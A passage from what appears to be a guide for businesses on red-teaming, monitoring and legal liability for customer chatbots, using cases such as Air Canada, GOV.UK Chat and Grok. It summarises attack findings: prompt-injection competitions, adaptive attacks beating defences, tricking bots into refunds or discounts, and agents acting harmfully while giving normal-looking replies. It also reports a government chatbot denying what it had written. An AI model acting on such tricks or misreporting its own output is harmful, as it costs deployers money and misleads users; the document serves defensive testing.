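Red-teaming can mean anything from an afternoon of rude questions to a month-long competition, so a company that says it has red-teamed a tool has told the public very little. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed how the AI industry uses the practice and concluded that treating it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A red-team exercise is more useful if the tool's owner writes down beforehand which results would count as failures.

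### Deciding what counts as a failure

The forbidden results come from the threat model. For the supermarket assistant described earlier, which answers questions and can refund up to £20 for damaged food, the list might look like this:

| Forbidden result | What counts as a failure | What a failure means for the launch |
|---|---|---|
| It pays a refund that the rules don't allow | The payment system sends the money (testers count mere promises separately) | Launch without refunds |
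| It shows somebody else's order | Any detail from another account appears, even a first name | No launch |
| It sends shoppers to an outside site | The reply contains a link to any site but the chain's own | Fix it first |
| It swears, insults the chain or takes a political side | Two of three staff, scoring separately, wouldn't want to see the reply in a newspaper | Fix it if it happens in more than 1 in 50 tries |
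| It writes code or homework | It finishes the task | Launch anyway, with a cap on usage |

The chain can choose other limits, but it should choose them before testing starts, because a team close to launch is likely to excuse any failures the tests find.

Software can check the server's records for refunds, leaked orders and outside links. Judging insults takes a person, or a language model whose scores people check. In a public attack competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a program checked whether the AI agent had carried out the forbidden action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10.

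The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) sets out 15 steps, which is more than a small shop needs. But it sensibly recommends that the team agree whom to alert about a serious finding before testing starts, so that testers who discover on a Friday evening that they can read other people's orders already know whom to phone.

### Choosing and briefing the testers

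People who built a tool tend to ask it the questions they prepared it for, so it helps to have others test it too. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) recommends a test team of AI engineers, security specialists and, if possible, experts in ethics or compliance. A supermarket could add staff from its phone line, who have heard most of the false stories customers tell. The team also needs people who speak the customers' other languages, because the model will answer in languages the other testers can't read.

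For GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service asked colleagues from across government to try their hardest to make the tool misbehave. It also brought in the AI Security Institute, which is part of the same department. These testers were outside the team but all worked in government, and a journalist or an opposition researcher would probably have tried other things.

The instructions testers receive also affect what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and gave each to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad kind of harm or one exact harm than when they named something in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm,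 and less often when the instructions included formal definitions of it.

Human testers may respond differently, and the harms in the experiment were more serious than a rude poem. Still, a deployer loses little by giving one group a broad brief ("embarrass this supermarket") and another an exact one ("get £20 for an order that never existed"). The deployer should keep the briefs with the results, because a low success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the testers were trying to do.

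### Running the attacks

Testers should hold whole conversations with the tool, because a dishonest customer who is refused will usually try again with a more convincing story. Most studies test single messages, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), and the researchers interviewed for it thought tests should cover exchanges over many turns.

Automated testing software can send thousands of attacks overnight, and it is good for checking that old tricks still fail. Its results are weaker evidence that a chatbot or image generator is safe. OWASP warns that a model can pass most of the software's tests and fail others, and that people still need to check whether the software labelled the results correctly.

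Attacks adapted to a defence succeed far more often than a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tuned to each defence got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Against two defences that relied on careful prompt wording, a standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded over 95 per cent of the time. The team assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, which a casual user doesn't have, but participants in its online competition also made 443 successful attacks on these two defences.

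The tests should cover more than the chat. OWASP divides testing into the model, the safeguards around it, the wider system of servers and suppliers, and how people use the tool. The password 123456 on McDonald's recruitment site was a flaw in the wider system. OWASP also suggests testing content filters directly with handwritten examples, which is quicker than getting the model to produce harmful text.

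After each fix, the team has to run the tests again, with more than one attempt per attack. If an attack used to work once in 20 tries on average, there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 new tries will all fail even if the fix did nothing. It takes 59 failed tries in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to abuse a tool and none succeeds. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 1 per cent, but they can't rule out 0.9 per cent. More generally, if all n attempts fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

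Even a very low rate adds up. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 0.1 per cent of attacks succeed, 5,000 attacks give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. The supermarket's assistant has 400,000 conversations a month. If one in 500 were an attack, it would receive 5,000 attacks in just over six months.

| Clean tries in testing | Highest success rate still possible (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 5,000 real tries at that rate |
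|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Practically certain |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 39% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5% |

Almost no deployer will run 300,000 good tests, so the owner of a popular tool should plan on some attack working eventually. This is a strong reason to cap refunds and rehearse shutting the tool down.

GOV.UK Chat's guardrails stopped all 508 of the jailbreak attempts that the Government Digital Service counted. By the same rule, the true success rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent. It could be higher still if the attempts weren't independent, and they probably weren't, since one person may have sent twenty versions of the same trick.

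Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test to predict rare failures. A prompt that a model nearly always refuses may still occasionally work, so they estimated each prompt's chance of success. They then used the ten highest chances to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set would be to succeed. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

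Few shops would go to that trouble, but they can copy the easy part by taking the attacks that came closest to working and sending them another hundred times. The forecasts also depend on future attacks resembling the ones in the test.

### Why real attackers do better than the arithmetic

The arithmetic assumes that every try is independent and has the same chance of success. Real attackers learn from each refusal and tell each other what worked. Suppose it takes 1,000 tries to find a wording that works half the time. If the finder posts it and 1,000 people each try it once, about 500 will succeed, compared with an average of one success from 1,000 independent tries at 0.1 per cent.

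The best evidence on how well copied attacks work comes from a public competition in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, and that more than 62,000 of those attempts broke the agents' rules. The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. When they tried one attack for each forbidden result, they got 20 to 60 per cent of the results, depending on the model. When they tried ten, most models failed on nearly all of them, so an attacker with a good collection of other people's attacks needed very few tries.

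In the later competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so attackers didn't seem to run out of ideas. A few skilled people had an outsized effect on the results, so a red team of twenty average testers may miss what one gifted tester would find.

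These competitions probably overstate the danger to a shop. They offered prize money, and contestants in the later one could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But a shop may use a cheaper and weaker model than those tested.

### Releasing the tool in stages

Testing can't rule out rare failures, so it helps if few people are using the tool when the first ones appear. GOV.UK Chat went through unusually many stages. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes three internal phases, including a red-team exercise, followed by a trial with a dozen users and another with 1,000 invited users. Later pilots had 10,136 users on the website and 641 in the GOV.UK app. In 2026 the team began opening the tool to everyone who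 uses the app, before testing it across the website.

A supermarket could do the same in a month or two, starting with its own staff and then showing the chat window to 1 per cent of visitors, then 10 per cent, then everybody. Before each step, it should decide which results would stop the rollout.

Small trials provide more information about honest users than about attackers. Jailbreak attempts made up about 2 per cent of questions across the two later GOV.UK pilots. If the rate was the same in the app trial, its 2,670 questions included about 50 attempts. Even if all of them failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 6 per cent. Invited users are probably also less hostile than the public, so a deployer still needs its red team.

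The US government seems to have moved faster with America.gov, the chatbot whose answers contradicted President Trump. On 29 September 2026, the day it launched, it told people that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the 2020 election result, and Democratic politicians promptly shared its answers. Nobody had to trick the chatbot, and the question was one of the most predictable it could face. Including that question in a test set would at least have let officials choose their policy on it before launch.

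### Testing again after changes

An update, such as the one DPD blamed for its chatbot's swearing, can be a new model, a reworded prompt, new web pages or a different filter setting. The deployer may not hear about it if the vendor or model provider makes the change. Some changes made for other reasons also affect safety. GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer in its pilots, so the team considered showing the beginning of each answer before the model had finished writing it. Users liked this in tests, but the Government Digital Service found that it would have to redesign some guardrails, presumably because they check the complete reply and users would see part of it before that check.

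The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes automated tests that check each change against fixed measures, backed by experts who read the conversations. The team uses six criteria, including "reputational safety", and a change is meant to improve at least one without making the others worse. This protects against the common mistake of preventing a rude answer by making the tool refuse many legitimate questions.

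### Watching the live tool

The analyst Ian Jacobs, quoted by CX Foundation, advises brands to keep testing with strange prompts after launch. The owner also has to watch what real users do. Useful alerts flag a visitor who sends hundreds of messages, a sudden rise in blocked messages, replies much longer than usual, and many accounts sending nearly the same words, which often means that somebody has published a trick for misusing the tool.

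The tool's actions deserve closer monitoring than its replies. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, most successful attacks had to make the agent do something harmful and then give the user a normal-looking reply, so anyone who read only the replies would have missed them. If the supermarket normally pays 300 refunds a day, the number will rarely exceed about 350 by chance, so an alert at 400 would warn staff well before the daily cap of 600 stops payments. A similar alert on password resets might have helped Meta discover the theft of Instagram accounts weeks earlier.

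The server should also record each conversation: the time, the exact text sent to the model, the versions of the model and system prompt, the tool calls and their results, and the reply as the user saw it. Staff can then check a viral screenshot by searching the records for its words. If the words are there, the screenshot is real; otherwise it is probably fake, provided the logging was working at the time. McDonald's could hardly have disputed the posts about its coding chatbot without records.

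A chatbot can't be relied on to report what it has said. Dent (2026), in *US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist*, reported that the America.gov chatbot would write its own version of the poem that closes the video game Minecraft and then deny having done so. A model can't check its earlier output unless the software gives it the record.

Keeping every conversation puts users' privacy at risk, because people type their addresses and illnesses into chat windows and a thief could steal the logs. A deployer could reduce the risk by deleting full records after 90 days, but it then couldn't use them to check a screenshot that surfaced later. GOV.UK Chat at least tells users at the start how it uses their conversation data.

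### Switching it off and explaining why

A deployer needs a way to replace the chatbot with fixed answers and a phone number within minutes, without a new software release. The deployer should also be able to switch off refunds while leaving the chat running. Somebody should test the switch to fixed answers on a quiet day before launch, in case it fails.

One named person on duty should have the authority to switch the tool off without calling a meeting. A reasonable rule is to do so at once if the tool is paying out money or showing people's data, and to take longer to decide if its answers are only silly. Gap kept its chatbot running after a few bad answers, while DPD switched off the AI part of its chat. Switching off stops the misuse sooner, but it also leaves honest customers without help, such as those waiting for a parcel.

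Public statements should cover what happened, what the owner has changed, and where customers can get help meanwhile. Promising that a failure won't happen again is risky because a clean test proves little. Before a pilot, the Government Digital Service told people that someone who set out to make GOV.UK Chat misbehave might succeed, and that ordinary users were very unlikely to see the results. That warning would have made a later screenshot less newsworthy.

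When an organisation doesn't explain why its chatbot's answers have changed, other people can supply their own explanation. The day after its launch, the America.gov chatbot answered the same question about 2020 by saying that it didn't comment on past elections. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated". Many readers probably assumed censorship. They may be right, but a model can also answer the same question differently on different days, and only a record of the settings could show whether they had been changed.

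The vendor often keeps the records and controls the off switch, so the deployer should agree with it beforehand who is on call at weekends, how quickly the deployer can see a conversation, and how much notice it gets of a new model. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) diagnoses incidents by the layer of the system where they arise, which also helps a deployer decide whom to call. The vendor can also share what it learns from attacks on its other clients, which a deployer couldn't see alone. Both should publish an address for security reports, which Paradox.ai hadn't done when researchers found the security flaw in McDonald's recruitment site.

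### A Saturday at the supermarket

The invented incident below combines a rude answer with a refund trick, so the chain has to decide which to deal with first.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:40 | A customer posts a rude poem that the assistant wrote about the chain's lasagne, and a story that gets a £20 refund without a photo of the food |
| 10:05 | The duty manager's phone shows an alert: more than 50 refunds in 25 minutes, against a usual eight |
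| 10:10 | She searches the server's records and finds the poem, along with 60 refund claims that tell nearly the same story |
| 10:15 | She presses the switch. Refunds stop, and the chat gives fixed answers and a phone number |
| 10:30 | The vendor's engineer finds that an update on Friday evening dropped the instruction to ask for a photo |
| 11:00 | The chain confirms that the poem is real, says it has paused the assistant, and tells customers how to claim by phone |
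| 12:00 | The vendor moves the photo rule out of the system prompt and into the refund software, then reruns every test with the two new attacks added |
| 14:00 | The refund story fails in all 60 tries. The assistant still writes a rude poem in one try out of 60 |
| 14:30 | The duty manager turns the assistant back on |

The trick worked about 70 times before the switch and cost the chain £1,400. Without the alert, the chain might not have noticed until the daily cap stopped payments at £12,000.

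The 60 clean tries alone would be weak evidence, since attacks could still succeed up to 5 per cent of the time. They are more convincing here because the refund software now rejects any claim without a photo, whatever the customer tells the model. Someone could still upload a picture of another person's broken eggs, but that takes more effort than copying a sentence. The poem falls within the chain's limit of 1 in 50, though 60 tries are too few to be sure the true rate does, and another rude poem would do the chain little harm.

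If the search at 10:10 had found no poem, the duty manager would have checked that the logging was working and asked the customer when the conversation took place. The chain could then have said that it had searched its records and found no such conversation, without accusing anyone of lying. The manager would still have stopped the refunds, because the alert didn't depend on the screenshot.

On Monday the chain and the vendor ask why Friday's update went live without the tests. The vendor agrees to run them before every change, and to make no more changes on Friday evenings.

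## Who is legally responsible for what the tool says and does?

When customers trick a supermarket's chatbot into granting refunds, the chain will want back any money it has paid out, and the customers may want any refunds the chatbot promised but didn't pay. Courts have ruled on very few disputes of either kind. Regulators and law firms have written much more, but mostly to predict what a court would do, and the answer can differ between countries.

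### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

The best-known decision concerns a customer who used a chatbot in good faith. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt used Air Canada's website to look for a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could still claim a reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way flights at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The airline refused, although one of its staff later admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

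Moffatt won most of the claim against Air Canada on 14 February 2024 in the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian tribunal that settles small disputes. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the case as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone misleading information that costs them money. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the chatbot's information was wrong, that the airline had been careless, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information, and that this caused a loss.

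Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another.

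He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages seem slightly too low, because the fares and taxes he lists add up to a loss of $670.88. He apparently made two $10 errors, both in the airline's favour.

The decision carries little formal weight. In an email to other private law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Moffatt's conversation with the chatbot took place about three weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may well have used scripts. The airline also relied on its contract terms without supplying a copy, so the tribunal never decided whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it.

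In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority similarly tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company built it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance is the regulator's interpretation of existing law, and a court could interpret that law differently.

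The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a non-binding statement on AI and English private law on 7 July 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce thinks that a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the business's own if the business presents its website as authorised information. Somebody who merely passes on text labelled as AI output, without knowing whether it is true, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. That may help a site that links to a general-purpose assistant, but would be little use to an airline whose chatbot answers customers' questions about fares.

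Under a rule called vicarious liability, an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong. Although the CMA compares chatbots with employees, the taskforce thinks this rule can't apply to a chatbot because a chatbot isn't a legal person, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains. A customer who sues in negligence would therefore have to show that somebody was careless in designing, testing or running the tool. That may not be hard in most cases, but a deployer could point to proper testing as evidence that it wasn't careless.

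### Does a promise count if the customer tricked the tool into making it?

Moffatt's case wouldn't help somebody who tricked a chatbot. Chris Bakke got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Tahoe for a dollar, but he wrote the instructions that produced that answer. He could hardly claim that the answer misled him, and he lost nothing by it.

He would do better to argue that he and the dealer had made a contract. Courts and lawyers have long dealt with sellers who mistakenly name an absurd price. HC Solicitors' *Buying goods at unintentionally low prices* (2017) gives almost the same example under English law, in which a website sells a new car for £20 instead of £20,000. The seller may be able to cancel even after the sale if the mistake was honest and the buyer should have noticed it.

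An English court applied similar reasoning in *Longley v PPB*, a dispute over a bet. The customer had asked for £1,300 each way but claimed on a bet of £13,000 each way. DLA Piper (2022) reports that the court found no contract for the larger bet, and said the customer couldn't have enforced one anyway because he knew about the mistake.

A tricked chatbot is a slightly different problem, because nobody at the dealership typed the wrong price. The closest written rule is in UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which the United Nations commission on trade law drafted for countries to adopt. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a surprising result alone doesn't change this. Under article 8, which countries can leave out, the other side can't rely on the action if the system's user could not reasonably have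 expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Bakke would surely lose under article 8, because he knew that the dealer didn't expect to sell a Tahoe for a dollar. But the rule could become less helpful to deployers as these tricks become better known. A deployer that ignores a published trick might struggle to show that it could not have expected the result, and on a literal reading it would then lose the protection even against somebody acting in bad faith. A judge probably wouldn't apply the rule that strictly over a one-dollar car, but might over a 30 per cent discount. The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, and no court seems to have ruled on the Chevrolet exchange.

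In February 2026, a business owner in Britain asked for legal advice in an anonymous post on Reddit. By his account, a customer talked his website's chatbot into a 25 per cent discount, then into 80 per cent. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* adds that this took an hour and that the chatbot made up a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code in the order's comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. According to dev.ua, the order was worth £8,000 and the customer threatened to sue. Neither account mentions a court case, and both rely on the owner's post.

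Hinojosa argues that businesses should generally be bound by what their chatbots promise, under a rule called apparent authority. The rule requires a business to honour a deal its agent had no permission to make, if the business's own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe the agent had permission. Putting a chatbot with the company's logo in the official help window fits that description fairly well. The business can also test and monitor the chatbot, whose limits the customer can't see.

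This argument works well for honest customers. It is much weaker for one who spent an hour pushing up a discount and then saw the ordering system reject the code, because by then the customer had good reason to doubt the offer was genuine. Hinojosa acknowledges that the customer's behaviour makes the British dispute easier to resolve.

The table applies these ideas to a £40 kettle under English law. The results are predictions, since no English court has decided such a case.

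| How the shopper got the lower price | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The chatbot wrongly answers that the kettle is £30 this week | The shop can usually refuse before it accepts the order, but not afterwards |
| The shopper asks for a discount and the chatbot agrees to £30 | Uncertain, because a shop might well give such a discount |
| The shopper falsely claims that a manager agreed to £30 | The shop can probably refuse, because the shopper lied to get the price |
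| The shopper overrides the chatbot's instructions and gets it for £1 | The shop can almost certainly refuse |

A Chinese court has ruled on a promise that a chatbot made without being tricked into it. In June 2025 a man used an AI app to look up a university, and the app invented a campus. When he challenged the answer, the app promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and Sixth Tone reports that neither side appealed.

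The court reasoned that an AI isn't a legal person, so it can't express an intention that binds anyone. Liang explains in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, a summary for the law firm Gowling WLG, that the court also required proof of fault to make the company pay for an error. Clear warnings to users and reasonable technical precautions count in a company's favour.

The Canadian and Chinese decisions answer different questions, although they appear to conflict. Rivers decided that an airline must compensate a customer it carelessly misled. He did not consider whether the chatbot had made a contract. The Hangzhou court refused to treat a machine's promise as the company's own.

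Its reasoning seems too broad. If software could never express a company's intention, it would be hard to explain why an ordinary purchase from an online shop binds the shop when no human looks at the order. UNCITRAL avoids this problem by providing that a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed what the system did. A better test would be what the company set the tool up to do. An assistant that a supermarket has set up to give £20 refunds can surely commit it to one, but on this test a university's search tool couldn't commit the university to paying compensation, because it wasn't set up to do that.

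A deployer that says a user tricked its tool also needs evidence. Moffatt used a screenshot to prove what the chatbot had written, and Air Canada did not dispute it. Air Canada produced no better figures for the bereavement fare, so Rivers also assumed it had none. A deployer that deletes its chat records after 90 days should therefore keep those of anyone who has complained, because a dispute can last much longer, as Moffatt's 15-month dispute did.

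### False statements and dangerous advice

People who never used the tool may also want to sue, for example over a false claim it made about them. A court in Hamburg held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on X, liable for a false claim that a German association received government money. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) is a short machine-written summary, so it is a weak guide to the court's reasoning. According to the summary, the ruling covers publicly accessible statements. Grok replies in public on X, whereas a shop's chatbot replies to one person.

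The taskforce thinks that in England a company counts as the publisher of a defamatory statement if it "participated in, or authorised" the publication. According to Mishcon de Reya, this is more likely if staff check the AI's output before it goes out, or if the company deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business. A company that skips the checks could still count as the publisher, because the second factor would still apply to a public bot.

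If a user coaxes a chatbot into insulting a rival firm and posts a screenshot, the rival would probably have a better claim against the user for posting it than against the chatbot's owner. But the owner has less of an excuse if the tool posts its replies publicly, as Grok does.

Dangerous advice mostly falls under negligence. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises the taskforce's view that careless users of AI and developers of narrowly targeted applications are more likely to be liable for foreseeable harm than developers of general-purpose models. A company that offers a medicine chatbot, for example, should expect questions about doses. A court could reduce the damages of a person who followed advice they knew to be risky, as it would for a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing about a serious hazard on it.

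Misuse by somebody else usually weakens a claim against the tool's owner. The taskforce compares AI with a knife, whose maker isn't generally liable for a stabbing because the criminal's decision breaks the link between the maker and the injury. But a developer or deployer could still be liable if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if they should have prevented the misuse and didn't. A&O Shearman adds that a party can be liable for creating the "source of danger" that someone else exploits.

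These exceptions could be important in cases like the Instagram account thefts. The thieves made their own decision, as the man with the knife did, but Meta had let its support assistant reset passwords without a working check on who was asking. Under the taskforce's approach, an account holder would have a fair argument that Meta should have prevented the theft. By contrast, a deployer whose harmless shop chatbot helped someone write an abusive letter would have a strong defence.

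How much testing the law requires is unsettled. Lawyers at the American firm Foley & Lardner write that a company's failure to test for prompt injection might count as negligence, a product defect or a breach of a future law. The taskforce would look at decisions about design, testing and deployment. A written threat model and dated test results are therefore useful evidence that a deployer took care, though they could also show that it knew about a problem and launched anyway.

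### Pictures of real people

In Chinese court cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, users had uploaded his picture to image platforms to train models that produced look-alikes. Liang explains that the courts found the platforms liable for helping with the copyright infringement, and that liability depends on whether a platform profits and lacks reasonable controls. On that reasoning, a company that makes money from an image generator can't avoid liability just because its users typed the requests.

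Grok has drawn more official action than any other branded tool, because users made it undress women and children in photographs. Governments acted quickly at first but have been slow to reach decisions since.

| Place | What officials did in 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Blocked Grok between 10 and 16 January | All three restored access by 1 February |
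| United Kingdom | The communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and the data protection regulator did so on 3 February | Ofcom was still issuing updates on its case in October |
| European Union | The European Commission announced an investigation in late January | It had not announced a decision by 3 December |
| France | Prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February and summoned Elon Musk to a hearing on 20 April | Musk didn't attend, and the investigation went on |
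| Canada | The privacy commissioner investigated | In June the commissioner found that Grok had broken privacy law |
| United States | California's attorney general opened an investigation in January, and the city of Baltimore sued xAI in March | |

Several people have also sued, including Ashley St. Clair, three teenagers from Tennessee, and the British MP Jess Asato. Asato's claim is for misuse of private information, which could suit these cases better than defamation because a person can claim that a fake picture intrudes on their privacy even if nobody believes it is real.

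Only Canada's finding settles a legal question, and it concerns privacy. Ofcom (2026) published an update on its Grok investigation on 14 October, nine months after the investigation opened. The Philippines lifted its block after five days and Indonesia after about three weeks. Malaysia lifted its block after twelve days, once X had announced extra safety measures. The quickest results therefore came from governments that could block the tool, and they gave up that pressure early.

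The European case depends on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X had filed three annual risk reports and assessed Grok in none of them. One report rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. Citing internal documents, she also reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If the Commission agrees that X had to include Grok, a large platform could no longer leave an AI tool out of its risk reports by treating it as a separate product.

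An EU ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers AI-generated sexual or intimate content made without consent, and child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, against making this material (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

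The wording may leave out much of what people asked Grok for. For adults, the text Jarovsky quotes covers realistic material showing a person's "intimate parts" or the person in "sexually explicit activities". A photo altered to put a colleague in an ordinary bikini arguably shows neither. Canadian MPs faced the same question in the spring, when they amended a criminal bill to cover "nearly nude" AI images but voted down a proposal to cover sexualised or humiliating pictures, such as ones that add transparent swimwear or bruises.

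Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule as much as it needed to enforce the ones it had. That is a fair criticism of the Commission's slow progress with Grok. But the ban makes enforcement simpler, because officials can ask whether a tool produces the forbidden pictures, whereas under the older act they have to argue about whether a platform assessed its risks well enough. The ban also covers small companies, unlike the rules for very large platforms, so a brand that offers a photo editor for a summer campaign may have to show that its safeguards work.

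### What statutes add

So far, courts and regulators have mostly applied existing rules to chatbots. A few statutes deal with AI directly, and some of them bar defendants from blaming the AI for what it said or did.

California passed such a law, Assembly Bill 316, in 2025. Since the start of 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would have ruled out Air Canada's argument as Rivers understood it. The defendant can still dispute what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it, so a deployer could blame a user who tricked the tool.

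Utah's 2024 law on generative AI has a similar rule for consumer protection cases, under which a company can't excuse a misleading statement by saying that an AI made it. The law also requires a business to tell customers who ask that they are dealing with AI. Disclosure protects people from mistaking a chatbot for a member of staff, but it doesn't stop abuse, since people who set out to trick a chatbot already know what it is.

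The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated material as AI-generated in a form that software can read. Jarovsky notes that systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, and that breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. A mark could help trace a picture to an AI tool after it has spread without its original post. It is less useful against a fake chatbot reply, because a forger can type the words by hand.

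The EU's new product liability directive applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, so people injured by defective software don't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses like Moffatt's.

Strict product liability is narrower elsewhere. The taskforce thinks Britain's version probably covers AI only when it is built into physical goods such as household appliances, though Freshfields notes that the Law Commission is reviewing this. The Hangzhou court treated generative AI as a service, which puts it outside China's strict product liability rules.

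### Who pays in the end

A customer will usually claim against the deployer, because the deployer's name is on the tool. The deployer may then try to recover its losses from the vendor, and the vendor from the model provider. Freshfields quotes the taskforce's view that contracts will generally be the main basis for dividing these losses.

To take an invented example, a kettle shop pays a vendor £500 a month for its chatbot, and their contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, or £6,000. A faulty update by the vendor lets customers collect £20,000 in false refunds. The shop can recover at most £6,000 from the vendor and must bear the other £14,000 itself. If the vendor holds the account with the model provider, the shop may have no contract with that provider. A deployer should therefore read the limit on liability before the list of features.

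The contract should also settle what counts as a failure. Travers Smith's *B2C online terms* advises companies to make sure they can recover at least something from a software supplier if, for example, careless programming causes unintended payouts. A vendor could reply that its chatbot worked as designed and that a dishonest customer was to blame. Meta similarly wrote that its AI tool had functioned as intended during the Instagram thefts. The deployer could avoid that argument if the contract states which party pays when a user tricks the tool and which checks the vendor must keep running.

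People can still have a claim under English law without a contract. The taskforce gives the example of a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. The trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even after taking every reasonable step, and would then have to claim a contribution from the developer, according to A&O Shearman. The patient wouldn't have to work out which company made the mistake. Most shops don't owe their customers such a strict duty.

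A deployer can ask its supplier for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover particular losses. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI announced in 2023 that they would defend business customers against certain copyright claims over their models' output. These promises don't cover false refund offers or defamatory replies, and suppliers are unlikely to extend them to users who set out to copy someone's work, as the makers of fake Pixar posters did.

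A deployer that builds a tool on another company's model usually has to accept the provider's usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with the model. If visitors keep using a shop's chatbot to make material the policy forbids, the provider may hold the shop responsible and suspend its account, and the shop could lose its chatbot. Before launch, the shop should find out whom the provider would warn and how much time the shop would have to respond.

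Publicly blaming a supplier does not settle who is legally responsible. The CMA holds a business responsible even when someone else provides the AI, and expects the business to check that the supplier has trained the agent properly. Even if McDonald's blamed Paradox.ai for the security flaw in the McDonald's hiring site, and Paradox.ai accepted the blame, neither company's legal duties to the applicants would change.

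### Can the owner take action against the abuser?

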